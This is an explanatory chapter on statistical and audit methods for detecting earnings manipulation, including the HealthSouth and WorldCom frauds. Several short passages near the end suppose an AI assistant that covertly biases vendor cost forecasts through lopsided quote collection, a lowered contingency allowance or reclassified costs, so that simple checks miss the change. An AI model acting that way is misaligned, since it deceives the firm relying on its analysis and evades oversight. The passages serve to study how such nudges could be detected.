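Gow and Ding's textbook chapter *Earnings management* repeats much of this work on 1,000 US companies, with data from 1950 to 1991 and one test year per company. The tests generally have well under a 50% chance of detecting manipulation below 10% of assets at a single company. The replication increases the manipulation in steps of 10% of assets, so it gives no direct figures for 1% or 2%. But the median standard error of a company's estimated discretionary accrual, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is 7.3% of assets for the Jones model.

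As a rough estimate, if errors follow a normal distribution, a 5% test flags a company when its discretionary accrual exceeds 1.645 × 7.3%, or about 12% of assets. A company that shifted its accruals by 2% of assets would be flagged about 8% of the time, and one that shifted them by 5% about 17% of the time. For the invented company, the threshold is $60 million, which is three times its annual earnings if it earns the average 4% of assets. Its discretionary accrual of $11 million is well within the range of ordinary error.

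The same chapter describes a real case that was smaller still. In late 1993, less than two weeks before the financial year ended, Bausch & Lomb's contact lens division shipped large quantities of lenses to distributors, and some employees gave distributors unauthorised rights to return them. According to the SEC, this overstated the company's net income by at least $17.6 million, or 11%. That was about 0.7% of the company's total assets, which were about $2.5 billion the following year. With the median error above, the Jones model would have flagged the overstatement about 6% of the time, barely more often than it flags an honest company.

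Even the 5% false-alarm rate is hard to achieve. Among randomly chosen company-years in the replication, the Jones model flagged 10.3% for unusually high accruals and the modified Jones model flagged 10.6%, about twice the intended rate. This is probably partly because a regression fits the years used to estimate it more closely than it predicts a new year. A researcher who judges the new year by the errors in the old ones will therefore expect too small a prediction error. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney dealt with this by putting all the years into a single regression with PART as an extra variable. The coefficient on PART then equals the prediction error for the suspect year, and its standard error includes the uncertainty in the model's other coefficients.

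### Why unusual performance causes false alarms

Correcting the standard error does nothing for companies with extreme results, because there the prediction itself is biased. Kothari and colleagues explain the problem with a simple model in which a company sells a fixed share of its goods on credit and pays all its expenses in cash:

accruals = share of sales on credit × change in sales

If sales are as likely to rise as to fall, expected accruals are zero. But a fast-growing company will probably keep growing for a while, and a company that has just had an exceptionally good year will probably do worse the next year. Their expected accruals are therefore above or below zero even without manipulation. The Jones model includes the change in sales, but it assumes a straight-line relationship between that change and accruals, which may not hold for companies with unusual growth or losses.

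Jones's own result is open to this objection. Companies seeking protection from imports are often doing badly, and the models tend to produce negative discretionary accruals for such companies even without manipulation. Jones also found negative discretionary accruals, so some of the shortfall she measured may have come from poor trading rather than managers' choices.

A researcher could try to build a better equation for the effect of performance. The alternative is to find a company that performed similarly and assume that the model makes the same mistake about both. For each company, Kothari and colleagues found another in the same industry and year with the closest return on assets, which is net income divided by assets. They then subtracted its discretionary accrual:

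matched discretionary accrual = company's discretionary accrual − matched company's discretionary accrual

If a struggling retailer has a discretionary accrual of −3% of assets and an equally unprofitable retailer has −4%, subtracting the second from the first gives a matched figure of 1%. Before matching, the first retailer seemed to be lowering its earnings. Now it seems to be raising them slightly, though the difference is more probably due to chance.

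To measure false alarms, the researchers drew 250 random groups of 100 companies, added no manipulation, and tested whether each group's average discretionary accrual was below zero. They then repeated this within particular types of company. A correct test would flag 5% of the groups. These are the shares that it actually flagged in the 2002 draft, with matching on the previous year's return on assets:

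| Companies in the group | Jones model | Jones model with matching |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Lowest quarter by sales growth | 33.6% | 8.8% |
| Lowest quarter by operating cash flow | 61.6% | 10.0% |
| Lowest quarter by earnings relative to share price | 84.8% | 18.4% |
| Highest quarter by operating cash flow | 4.8% | 12.4% |

Matching removed most of the false alarms among weak companies but added some among companies with high cash flow. The modified Jones model did worse than the original on companies with low sales growth, flagging 70.4% of groups. In the industry version, researchers subtract the change in receivables for every company, so differences in growth can easily look like manipulation.

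Some of these "false" alarms may have been real. Companies with poor results may well manipulate their earnings more often, and a random sample of them may include some that did. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the matched company may have been manipulating its own earnings, in which case the subtraction removes the manipulation common to both. A matched test therefore measures only how much more the suspect companies manipulated than others with similar results.

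### What matching costs in power

Matching subtracts one noisy number from another. If the two companies' errors are unrelated, the variance of the difference is double that of a single company, and the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In the draft, the standard deviation rose from about 10% of assets to between 14% and 16%, depending on the version, which suggests that the paired companies shared little error beyond the average effect of performance. A researcher would need about twice as many companies to recover the lost precision.

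The published version of the study, Kothari, Leone and Wasley (2005), includes what have become the standard figures for this loss. As Feng and colleagues report them, these are the shares of groups of 100 companies in which each test detected an upward shift:

| Shift in every company's accruals | Modified Jones model | Performance-matched model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of assets | 21.2% | 12.8% |
| 2% of assets | 38.0% | 26.8% |
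| 4% of assets | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The smallest manipulation that the modified Jones model detects 80% of the time is therefore somewhere between 2% and 4% of assets, and for the matched model it is above 4%. A manipulation of 4% is as large as the average company's entire net income, and Feng and colleagues argue that it would be obvious without a statistical test. They also criticise researchers for working so hard to avoid false alarms when auditors and investors usually lose more from a missed manipulation.

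Part of the unmatched model's apparent advantage, however, comes from false positives. In the 2002 draft, the Jones model flagged 61.6% of groups with low operating cash flow when there was no manipulation, and 90.4% after the researchers had lowered accruals by 2% of assets.

The same bias can hide manipulation in the other direction. When the researchers raised accruals by 4% of assets in companies with low cash flow, the Jones model detected the increase in only 11.6% of groups, because the increase first had to offset the model's negative bias. The matched version detected it in 38.0%. Matching generally reduces power, but it improved detection of inflated earnings at weak companies, which investors would particularly want to catch.

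Matching can also change the conclusion of a study. Earlier researchers had found that companies raised their accruals before selling new shares, apparently to get a better price. Kothari and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,561 listed companies that sold more shares between 1980 and 1998. In the year before the sale, the average discretionary accrual was 1.3% of assets under the Jones model but only 0.28% after matching, too small to distinguish from zero. The companies had often been performing well, and part of the Jones estimate apparently reflected that performance rather than manipulation. Two years before the sale, however, the matched figure was still 1.05% and statistically significant.

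### Testing a group and testing one company

A group test can find a shift that would be invisible in any one company, for the same reason that averaging 100 forecasts can reveal a 2% bias. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the individual residuals divided by the square root of the number of companies. Kothari and colleagues used this in an ordinary t-test:

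t = average discretionary accrual / (standard deviation / √number of companies)

The next table shows the thresholds this arithmetic gives for 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, using the standard deviations from the 2002 draft of 10.1% without matching and 14.5% with it. The calculation assumes normal, independent and unbiased errors:

| Companies tested together | Jones model | Jones model with matching |
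|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of assets | 36% of assets |
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

In the published simulations, matching did a little worse than this, detecting a 4% shift in only 60% of groups of 100 companies. But a researcher still needs 100 times as many companies to detect a shift one-tenth the size.

As with the forecasts, the conclusion applies only to the group. If 1,000 companies that had just issued shares report accruals 1% higher than expected on average, the result does not show whether every company added 1% or one in ten added 10%. Such a result is useful to an academic who wants to know whether a bonus plan or a share sale encourages manipulation, but much less useful to an auditor with one client.

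Larger groups also make any bias in the model more damaging. Suppose the model gives honest companies of a certain type residuals that are, on average, too high by 1% of assets, and individual residuals have a standard deviation of 10%. A test of 100 such companies would raise a false alarm 26% of the time, and a test of 400 would do so 64% of the time. When Kothari and colleagues increased their groups to 200 and 300 companies, power rose, but false alarms became more frequent in the groups with unusual characteristics.

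### Too many companies just above zero

In 1997, Burgstahler and Dichev looked for manipulation without making a prediction for each company. Managers have a strong reason to report a small profit instead of a small loss. If enough of them do so, too few companies will report earnings just below zero and too many will report earnings just above it.

To look for this, Burgstahler and Dichev divided each company's earnings by its market value, sorted the results into narrow intervals and counted the companies in each. They assumed that without manipulation the counts would change smoothly from one interval to the next. The expected number in an interval is then the average of its two neighbours:

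test statistic = (actual count − average of the two neighbouring counts) / standard deviation of that difference

In an invented set of 10,000 company-years, suppose that 60 companies with small losses manage to report small profits instead:

| Reported earnings | Count without manipulation | Count after 60 companies move |
|---|---|---|
| Second interval below zero | 180 | 180 |
| First interval below zero | 210 | 150 |
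| First interval above zero | 240 | 300 |
| Second interval above zero | 270 | 270 |

The interval just below zero contains 150 companies, while its neighbours average 240. The difference of 90 is more than five times its standard deviation of about 16. The true shortfall is 60, and the test overstates it because the companies that moved are counted in one of the neighbouring intervals. Even so, the test has found 60 manipulators among 10,000 company-years, although each may have changed its earnings by a tiny amount. An accrual model would have no realistic chance of finding them.

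The test works only where managers are trying to reach a target, such as zero earnings, and it cannot identify which companies manipulated their earnings to get there. In the example, four out of five companies with small profits earned them honestly. The test would also miss managers who raised earnings by the same amount across the whole range, since this would shift the curve without leaving a gap.

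Researchers agree that the published data contain a gap at zero, but they disagree about its cause. In *Why Are Earnings Kinky*, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) could not confirm that companies with small profits had reached them by boosting their discretionary accruals. Others argue that the gap comes from how researchers scale earnings and select their samples, one of the rival explanations Degiannakis (2023) describes.

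Scaling earnings by share price could produce a gap just below zero. For example, one company might earn 5 cents a share and another lose 5 cents. Investors usually pay more for profitable companies, so the first might trade at $20 and the second at $8. The profit is then 0.25% of the share price, and the loss is 0.63%. If each interval is half a percentage point wide, the profitable company falls in the first interval above zero, but the other falls in the second interval below it. Across thousands of companies, this would thin out the interval just below zero even without manipulation. Sample selection could have a similar effect if a database leaves out more companies with small losses than with small profits.

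Failing to find boosted accruals is weaker evidence against manipulation than it may appear. A company can turn a loss of 0.2% of assets into a profit of 0.1% by raising accruals by only 0.3% of assets. If one in five companies with small profits had done this, the average increase across the whole group would be 0.06% of assets. If residuals have a standard deviation of 10% of assets, a test of 1,000 such companies would give a positive result about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if none had manipulated anything. Some managers may also have reached a profit by cutting spending, which would not appear as an unusual accrual.

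## Frauds of 1996 to 2003: how managers got past the auditors' samples

Unlike outside researchers, auditors can ask for the invoice behind a figure. But between 1996 and 2003, managers at two large American companies, HealthSouth and WorldCom, reported billions of dollars in false earnings, and outside auditors approved the accounts. HealthSouth staff spread the false amounts over many small entries, while WorldCom staff made a few very large ones.

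### How HealthSouth filled the gap

HealthSouth ran more than 1,800 rehabilitation clinics, surgery centres and other medical facilities. Before publishing each quarter's results, its senior officers compared actual earnings with what Wall Street analysts expected. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, filed in March 2003, alleges that when earnings fell short, the founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, told managers to "fix it". Senior accounting staff then held meetings, which by 1997 they were calling "family meetings", to decide which false entries would make up the difference.

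Scrushy maintained that he had not known of the fraud, and a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. The SEC won a civil judgment ordering him to pay $81 million. The fraud itself is not in dispute. By October 2003, fifteen former officers had pleaded guilty, including all five former chief financial officers.

Accounts differ on when it began. The complaint puts the start soon after the company listed its shares in 1986. Conference slides from HCCA, an association of health care compliance staff, begin with the second quarter of 1996, when HealthSouth was going to miss expectations by one cent. These are the complaint's approximate figures for earnings before tax in later years:

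| Period | Actual | Reported | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −$191 million | $230 million | $421 million |
| 2000 | $194 million | $559 million | $365 million |
| 2001 | $9 million | $434 million | $425 million |
| First half of 2002 | $157 million | $340 million | $183 million |

Most of the false earnings came from an estimate. A clinic might bill $1,000 for a treatment but expect the insurer to pay only about $600, so it deducts $400 from revenue as a "contractual adjustment". If the accountants deduct $380 instead, revenue rises by $20. The SEC alleges that HealthSouth's staff chose this account because estimated amounts leave little paper trail and are harder to verify than other revenue. The staff chose amounts that would fill the earnings gap, so they did not need to believe any particular estimate.

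Bookkeeping rules require a matching change elsewhere, so from 1999 at the latest the staff added the same amount to the company's fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. They split it among many facilities under the label "AP Summary", with a different amount at each because identical increases would look suspicious, and passed the entries through several intermediate accounts. By the third quarter of 2002, about $800 million of the company's fixed assets, equal to 10% of its total reported assets, did not exist.

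HealthSouth (2004) announced the end of a roughly 14-month forensic review, conducted with help from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The reviewers found more than $2.7 billion of false or unsupported entries and $632 million of other misstatements (American Medical News, 2004).

### Did small entries defeat the sample?

Michael Vines, who had worked in HealthSouth's fixed assets department, described another part of the scheme to Congress in October 2003 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 1*, 2004). His supervisor told him to find expenses from $500 to just under $5,000 and move them to asset accounts, so that the full amount would no longer reduce that year's earnings. Vines said the auditors, from Ernst & Young, paid no attention to items below $5,000.

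Vines dealt with the auditors only through his supervisor, so he was repeating what people in his department believed about the audit. The SEC also alleges that staff kept false additions below a limit, but it describes a limit for each facility and gives no dollar figure. In both accounts, the staff knew which amounts the auditors would leave alone.

Small entries don't necessarily defeat audit sampling, though people often take HealthSouth as proof that they do. In the earlier $10 million example, a sample of 60 dollars still has about a 95% chance of reaching a false $500,000 if managers split it into, say, 200 entries of $2,500. Splitting the amount also creates more false records, which helps an auditor who samples records instead of dollars.

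But if the auditor ignores every item under $5,000, none of the 200 false entries can be selected, whether the auditor draws 60 dollars or 6,000. Suppose the items below that floor, genuine and false, total $4 million. One dollar in eight of that amount is false, so drawing 23 dollars at random from the small items alone would give a 95% chance of selecting a false entry.

If all the items under a $5,000 floor add up to less than the tolerable misstatement of $500,000, they cannot materially overstate the balance, even if every one is false. The auditor therefore has to add up the items below the floor before ignoring them. When a congressman asked Vines how auditors could have overlooked more than $1 billion of such items, he replied that they looked at individual costs and not at the overall total.

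Even a crude sample of the whole company's assets would probably have included some of the false ones. With 10% of all reported assets false, 60 dollars drawn at random from them would include about six false dollars on average, and the chance of including none is 0.2%.

### A forged invoice

Selecting a false item helps only if the auditor recognises it as false. The HealthSouth auditors selected one at least once, when they questioned an addition to the fixed assets at one facility. According to Vines, his supervisor searched the payments system for a genuine purchase of about the same amount, scanned the invoice and altered it for the auditors. The fake asset was in Kansas and the genuine one in Massachusetts. The SEC describes what appears to be the same incident, and also alleges that when auditors asked for a facility's list of assets, staff printed a new one with "AP Summary" replaced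 by the name of a specific piece of equipment.

This is an extreme case of the non-sampling risk described earlier, in which the chance of recognising a false record is zero. Checking every entry, as Vines recommended to Congress, would not have helped, but visiting the Kansas facility or calling the supplier would have shown that nobody had delivered the equipment.

Sampling also reduces the amount of forgery needed to hide a fraud. The staff needed documents only for the false assets the auditors asked about. Six forged invoices would have been enough to get through the sample of 60. Auditors learn much more from independent evidence on a few items than from company paperwork on many.

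Forged supporting documents are common in other frauds too. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. The perpetrators created false physical documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. Only 11% of cases involved no attempt at concealment.

### What insiders noticed

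Diana Henze, a vice president of finance at HealthSouth, noticed the fraud in 1998 without a sample or access to the invoices. Her job included combining the accounts of all the facilities at the end of each quarter. Senior accounting staff would meet and then ask her to reopen the books for more entries, sometimes for the third or fourth time, and earnings would jump afterwards. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that she could not recall the changes ever lowering earnings, and that they always brought earnings per share up to the analysts' estimate.

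Henze's supervisor first explained that the company was reversing allowances that had been too large. Any one such reversal could be honest, and Henze accepted the explanation until the same thing happened quarter after quarter. In late 1999 she complained formally to the compliance department. The head of that department ran the searches Henze suggested and found large entries, but was not allowed to see the documents behind them. Her own superior later told her the matter was closed. Henze was passed over for promotion, and the company's controller told her it was because she would not do what "they wanted".

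The internal auditors could not have helped her much. About ten of them covered some 1,800 facilities, their chief reported to Scrushy, and they had no access to the corporate books, where staff combined the facilities' results. Employees also had a fraud hotline, but several feared that the company's security staff monitored it.

Ernst & Young had also received a warning, a November 1998 memo from an anonymous shareholder alleging improper bookkeeping. HealthSouth's senior lawyer reportedly promised an internal investigation, but a congressional committee later found no record of one. In March 2004 the *Wall Street Journal* linked such failures to risk-based auditing. At HealthSouth, auditors got much of their information about risk from the people committing the fraud.

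### WorldCom's few large entries

WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company, paid other networks to carry its customers' calls. In 2001 and early 2002, senior finance staff moved about $3.8 billion of these costs from expenses to assets, largely through quarterly entries of hundreds of millions of dollars. This let WorldCom spread the costs over several years and look far more profitable than it was. Investigators later found other false entries that raised the total considerably.

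Monetary-unit sampling works best on entries like these. Suppose a company records $8 billion of new assets in a year, and the auditor sets the tolerable misstatement at 5%, or $400 million. With a sample of 60 dollars, the auditor selects one dollar in every $133 million. A false entry of $500 million would contain at least three of the selected dollars, so the auditor is certain to select it.

WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not find the false entries. Investigators appointed by WorldCom's board reported in 2003 that the company had refused to give Andersen access to its computerised general ledger, the complete record of its entries. Without a complete list, an auditor cannot give each entry a known chance of selection. Andersen had also relied heavily on comparing totals with what it expected them to be. These comparisons falsely reassured the auditors because WorldCom's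 managers had chosen the false amounts to keep costs at their usual share of revenue.

WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, got into the accounting system. In the spring of 2002 they traced large transfers through the ledger and asked the finance staff for supporting documents, but there were none. Cooper took the matter to the board's audit committee, and WorldCom announced the misstatement in June.

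Both HealthSouth's small entries and WorldCom's huge ones got past the outside auditors. In each case the auditors depended on something managers could control or predict, whether the list of entries, the supporting documents or a limit.

Accrual models would probably have missed both frauds too. If a company records $100 million of telephone costs as an asset, earnings rise by $100 million. Reported cash flow from operations rises by the same amount, because the payment now counts as an investment. Accruals, the difference between the two, stay the same. The balance-sheet formula also shows no change because it includes current assets but not property, so it would also have missed HealthSouth's invented equipment.

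### New rules for auditors

The SEC's staff changed its guidance on small misstatements before either fraud became public. Many auditors had treated an error below 5% of earnings as too small to matter. In August 1999, Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99) rejected relying on this threshold alone. An error below 5% can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations or triggers a manager's bonus. The staff also warned companies against deliberate misstatements, even if each was small.

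Suppose analysts expect a company to earn 25 cents a share and it earns 24. Adding a false cent raises reported earnings by only about 4%, but it hides the miss. Similarly, the 2% nudge in the running case changes the outcome when the competing forecasts are close enough for it to reverse their order.

SAB 99 helps an auditor judge a small error after finding it, but finding it requires a much larger sample. If an error of $50,000 would be decisive in the $10 million balance, the auditor needs 600 selected dollars instead of 60, by the rule of three. Few auditors would do ten times the work on every balance in case a small error mattered.

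In late 2002 the AICPA issued a fraud standard that required auditors to test journal entries, the individual postings from which a company builds its accounts, because managers are likely to interfere with them. The PCAOB's AS 2401 contains the same requirement for audits of listed companies. It directs auditors to look for suspicious entries, such as those made at the end of a period with little explanation, those made by people who do not normally make them, and those in round numbers.

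HealthSouth's late entries fit this description well. Henze had noticed them by their timing and direction, without needing to know whether any single amount was reasonable. But journal-entry testing depends on a complete list of entries, and an auditor who picks out the right one may still accept a forged invoice for it.

The same standard required auditors to make some of their work unpredictable, for example by visiting different locations each year, arriving unannounced, changing how they select samples, or testing accounts that would normally be too small to attract attention. In the example with the $5,000 floor, suppose the auditor has a one-in-three chance each year of drawing the extra 23 items from below the floor. If the same proportion of false entries recurs, the chance of selecting at least one false entry over six annual audits is about 90%. Managers would have to forge support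 for items they had assumed nobody would check.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and the WorldCom announcement. The act created the PCAOB, made it illegal for managers to mislead auditors, and required companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. It also required audit committees to set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously, and chief executives and chief financial officers to certify the accounts personally.

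Certification did not stop executives from lying. In August 2002, under a separate SEC order, Scrushy and HealthSouth's chief financial officer swore that the company's 2001 annual report contained no untrue statement, although it overstated earnings by more than 4,700%. But the chairman of the congressional hearing said the new certifications had led at least one of the company's chief financial officers to go to the Justice Department. If so, the threat of personal liability exposed a fraud that years of audits had missed.

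### How frauds come to light today

The ACFE study covers cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits exposed 15%, and reviews by management another 13%. External audits exposed about 2%, although outside firms audited the accounts of 83% of the organisations.

The 2% figure is a poor estimate of an external audit's chance of finding a fraud. Most of the cases in the study involved theft or corruption, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, and three-quarters of the losses were no more than $600,000. Many of these losses would be below the tolerable misstatement of a large company, so its auditors would not plan their samples to find them. The study also leaves out undiscovered frauds and those that the prospect of an audit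 deterred.

Organisations that used surprise audits discovered frauds after a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months elsewhere, and their median loss was about half as large. This is consistent with the case for unpredictable testing but does not prove that surprise audits caused the differences. Larger organisations were over three times as likely to use surprise audits as those with fewer than 100 employees, and were also more likely to have each of the other controls in the study.

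The importance of tips is a problem for anyone trying to detect nudges in AI analyses. Henze could report the changes at HealthSouth because making them took several people, and she saw part of what they did. An assistant can lower a contingency allowance from 10% to 8% without involving a colleague who might object, so the firm would have to rely much more on its own tests or on records of how the assistant produced the forecast.

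## After 2002: managers move from accounting estimates to operating decisions

Staff at HealthSouth and WorldCom falsified their companies' accounts. Managers can also reach an earnings target by changing what the company does, for example by cancelling research or holding a sale in December, and reporting the results accurately. This is called real earnings management. It is usually legal, and an auditor who checks every invoice will find them all genuine.

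### Why accrual models miss operating decisions

Suppose that the invented company with $500 million of assets is going to miss its earnings target by $1 million. Ignoring tax, its managers could close the gap in any of these ways:

| Action | Earnings | Cash flow from operations | Accruals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow $1 million less for bad debts | +$1 million | no change | +$1 million |
| Cancel $1 million of research | +$1 million | +$1 million | no change |
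| Sell 200,000 extra units for cash at a discount | +$1 million | +$1 million | no change |
| Make 10,000 more units than it can sell | +$1 million | −$0.5 million | +$1.5 million |

Companies generally count research as an expense in the year they pay for it, so cancelling it raises earnings and cash flow equally and leaves accruals unchanged. The Jones model predicts accruals from revenue and equipment, so its prediction doesn't change either. The company's discretionary accrual is therefore $11 million with or without the cut.

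In the discount example, the units normally sell for $100 and cost $80 to make, so the company still earns $5 on each at $85. With the earlier coefficient of 0.10, the Jones model predicts that the extra $17 million of sales will bring $1.7 million of accruals. Cash sales bring none, so the discretionary accrual falls and the company looks less suspicious. If the customers buy on credit, the model may flag the unpaid bills even though the debts are genuine.

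Overproduction spreads fixed costs over more units. If a factory has $11 million of rent and salaries and makes only the 100,000 units it sells, each unit carries $110 of fixed cost. If it makes 110,000 and still sells 100,000, each carries $100, so the company reports $1 million less in costs on the units it sells. The other $1 million goes into inventory, along with $500,000 of materials for the extra units. An accrual model might flag the larger inventory, but the auditor will find 10,000 real units in the warehouse.

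An assistant that favours one vendor could similarly bias a cost forecast without lowering that vendor's contingency allowance. It could collect five installation quotes for that vendor's machine and one for the rival's, then use the lowest quote for each. Every quote would be genuine, and a model that predicts contingency allowances would show nothing unusual.

### What executives said they would do

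Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) interviewed 20 financial executives about these choices and surveyed 401 more, a number also given in Wilson's *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) cites the survey's findings that 80% of respondents would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and that 55.3% would delay a new project, even if this sacrificed a little of the company's value.

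What executives said in the survey may differ from what they do. Cutting an advertising budget is much easier to admit to than biasing an accounting estimate, especially soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Graham and his co-authors acknowledged that the scandals and the new certification rules might have changed managers' preferences. A single survey could not show how executives would have answered five years earlier.

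### Models of normal operations

Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, applied the logic of accrual models to operations. He used three expectation models, for cash flow from operations, production costs and discretionary spending, and treated the residuals as possible manipulation. With A for opening assets:

normal cash flow / A = k + a × (1 / A) + b × (sales / A) + c × (change in sales / A)

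normal production costs / A = k + a × (1 / A) + b × (sales / A) + c × (change in sales / A) + d × (last year's change in sales / A)

normal discretionary spending / A = k + a × (1 / A) + b × (last year's sales / A)

He estimated the coefficients separately for each equation, industry and year. Production costs are the cost of goods sold plus the change in inventory. In the factory example, overproduction lowers the reported cost of goods sold from $16 million to $15 million but raises production costs from $16 million to $16.5 million, because production costs include the cost of the unsold units.

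Discretionary spending covers research, advertising, and selling and administrative costs. The equation that predicts it uses last year's sales because managers may have inflated this year's. A model based on inflated sales would predict more spending, so a company that had cut nothing would seem to have cut its budget.

A discount should show up as high production costs for the level of sales. On average, Roychowdhury's coefficients predict about 83 cents of production costs for each extra dollar of sales, while the discounted units cost 94 cents per dollar. The difference is about $1.9 million of abnormal production costs, or 0.4% of the company's assets. Cash flow is a less reliable sign. The coefficients predict about 7 cents of cash per extra dollar of sales, and the discounted sales bring in about 6. Cutting research raises cash flow, so a company that also offers discounts may look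 normal.

Roychowdhury applied the models to 21,758 company-years from 1987 to 2001. His suspects were 503 company-years with profits between zero and 0.5% of assets, just above the gap that Burgstahler and Dichev had found. He compared them with all the other company-years, and then only with those whose profit or loss was within 7.5% of assets:

| Average difference for suspects, as a share of assets | Against all others | Against those closer to zero |
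|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cash flow | −2.0% | −1.7% |
| Abnormal discretionary spending | −5.9% | −1.8% |
| Abnormal production costs | +5.0% | +2.8% |

The difference in discretionary spending shrinks by more than two-thirds in the closer comparison, so much of it probably came from ordinary differences between companies. The remaining difference is still statistically significant and supports the suggestion that some companies just above zero cut spending rather than boosted their accruals.

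A company with weak demand might also cut prices and budgets for good business reasons. If that explained the pattern, Roychowdhury argues, companies with slightly worse results should show it too, and mostly they did not. The pattern was also weaker where institutional investors, such as pension funds, owned more of the shares. That is hard to explain if the cuts were good management, since these investors would have no reason to discourage them.

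Later findings differ on whether such actions do harm. Hussainey and Al-Shattarat, in *The impact of abnormal real earnings management to meet earnings*, found that UK companies with unusual operations around earnings targets later performed better. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* reports that the increase in real earnings management after 2002 lowered companies' value and that investors were slow to notice.

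### The change around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In a 2008 journal article, Cohen and his co-authors tracked both kinds of earnings management across 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. They measured accrual management by the size of discretionary accruals, whether positive or negative, because they had no reason to expect every company to push earnings in the same direction. Accrual management grew by about 0.3% of assets a year. It was 2.7% of assets above that trend in 2000 and 2001, the years of the scandals, and 1.5% below it after the act passed in 2002.

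After 2002, abnormal production costs were above trend by 3.2% of assets, and abnormal discretionary spending was below trend by 1.1%. Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies had switched from accruals to real earnings management, possibly because it is harder to detect.

They also looked at companies that had just reached a target. Among those that narrowly avoided a loss, the average discretionary accrual fell from 7.3% of assets before the act to 5.2% after it. Among those that narrowly matched or beat the previous year's earnings, it fell from 4.8% to 2.9%.

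The evidence on real earnings management is weaker because much of it relies on an index that adds abnormal cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending. High production costs and low discretionary spending both suggest manipulation, but the index gives the two measures the same sign, so a company that cuts its research budget gets a lower score. This may be why companies that had only just reached a target scored lower than other companies both before and after the act, the opposite of what Roychowdhury's results would suggest. The index was also well above its trend in 2000 and 2001, before Congress passed the act.

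### Choosing the cheaper method

If managers weigh the two methods against each other, companies should differ in the mix they use even within the same year. Zang (2012) tested this on companies that had probably managed their earnings to reach a target. She assumed that accrual management is harder or riskier when a company has a large or long-serving auditor, or when past manipulation has left little room for further adjustments in the accounts. She also assumed that real earnings management is harder or riskier for a company that is losing to its competitors, is short of money or has many institutional investors. Companies that faced greater obstacles to one method tended to use more of the other.

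Zang also used the order in which managers make these decisions. A company has to cut research or hold a sale before the year ends. In January, when it knows how far it is from the target, it can adjust only accounting estimates, such as its bad-debt allowance. She found that managers used accruals less when their operating decisions had already raised earnings more than expected.

This is better evidence of a trade-off than a change over time would be, because a recession or a scandal affects all companies in the same year. It still relies on residuals from models of accruals and operations, so any error that pushes the two sets of residuals in opposite directions can look like a trade-off.

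### Moving expenses without changing earnings

Managers can also raise reported core earnings, the profit from ordinary business, without changing total earnings. Investors and analysts often judge a company by its core earnings and ignore one-off costs, such as the cost of closing a factory. McVay (2006) studied whether managers move ordinary expenses into the one-off category, a practice researchers call classification shifting.

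Suppose a company has sales of $100 million, ordinary expenses of $92 million and $5 million of factory closing costs. If its accountants label $2 million of ordinary wages as closing costs, the accounts change like this:

| | Honest accounts | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 million | $100 million |
| Ordinary expenses | $92 million | $90 million |
| Core earnings | $8 million | $10 million |
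| One-off costs | $5 million | $7 million |
| Total earnings | $3 million | $3 million |

Total earnings, cash flow and accruals don't change, so an accrual model has nothing to detect. McVay instead built a model of expected core earnings. She found that companies with large one-off costs reported higher core earnings than the model predicted, and that the excess tended to disappear the following year. The reversal matters because a real improvement in core earnings, such as one from closing a bad factory, should last.

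An assistant comparing vendors could move part of the installation cost of the machine it favours into a general line for site preparation. That machine would then look cheaper, but the project's total budget would still be right, so a test that checks only the total would miss the change.

### How much manipulation the models detect

Nguyen, Ibrahim and Giannopoulos (2022), in *Detecting earnings management*, tested both kinds of model on the same 19,424 UK company-years from 1991 to 2018. They drew 500 company-years at random, added manipulation of up to 10% of assets, and calculated how often each model would detect it. The accrual models generally detected it more often. When the manipulation was 2% of assets, the modified Jones model detected it 48% of the time and the best of the three accrual models 78% of the time. At 5% of assets, all three detected it roughly 100% of the time.

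On data with no manipulation, tests using the models of operations should have raised false alarms 5% of the time. They raised them 53% of the time for discretionary spending, 64% for production costs and at least 80% for cash flow. As the manipulation grew, the spending model at first flagged it less often, down to 8% of the time when the cut was 3% or 4% of assets. Before the cut, the sampled companies spent more than the model predicted, by about 3.5% of assets, so a cut of that size made them look normal.

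These rates probably exaggerate the problem. They appear to rest largely on one random sample, in which production costs were about two standard errors above the prediction. In another sample, which Nguyen and colleagues built so that the manipulation reversed the following year, production costs were below the prediction by about 2% of assets, so some of the apparent bias may be chance. The cash-flow test also simulates a discount poorly, because it adds the same amount to sales and to cash, as if the extra goods cost nothing to make.

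The standard errors give a fairer comparison. They were about 1.2% of assets for the modified Jones model, 1.7% for production costs and 2.0% for discretionary spending. If the models were unbiased, the smallest manipulation that each would detect 80% of the time in a group of 500 would be:

| Model | Detection threshold |
|---|---|
| Modified Jones | 3.0% of assets |
| Production costs | 4.2% |
| Discretionary spending | 5.0% |

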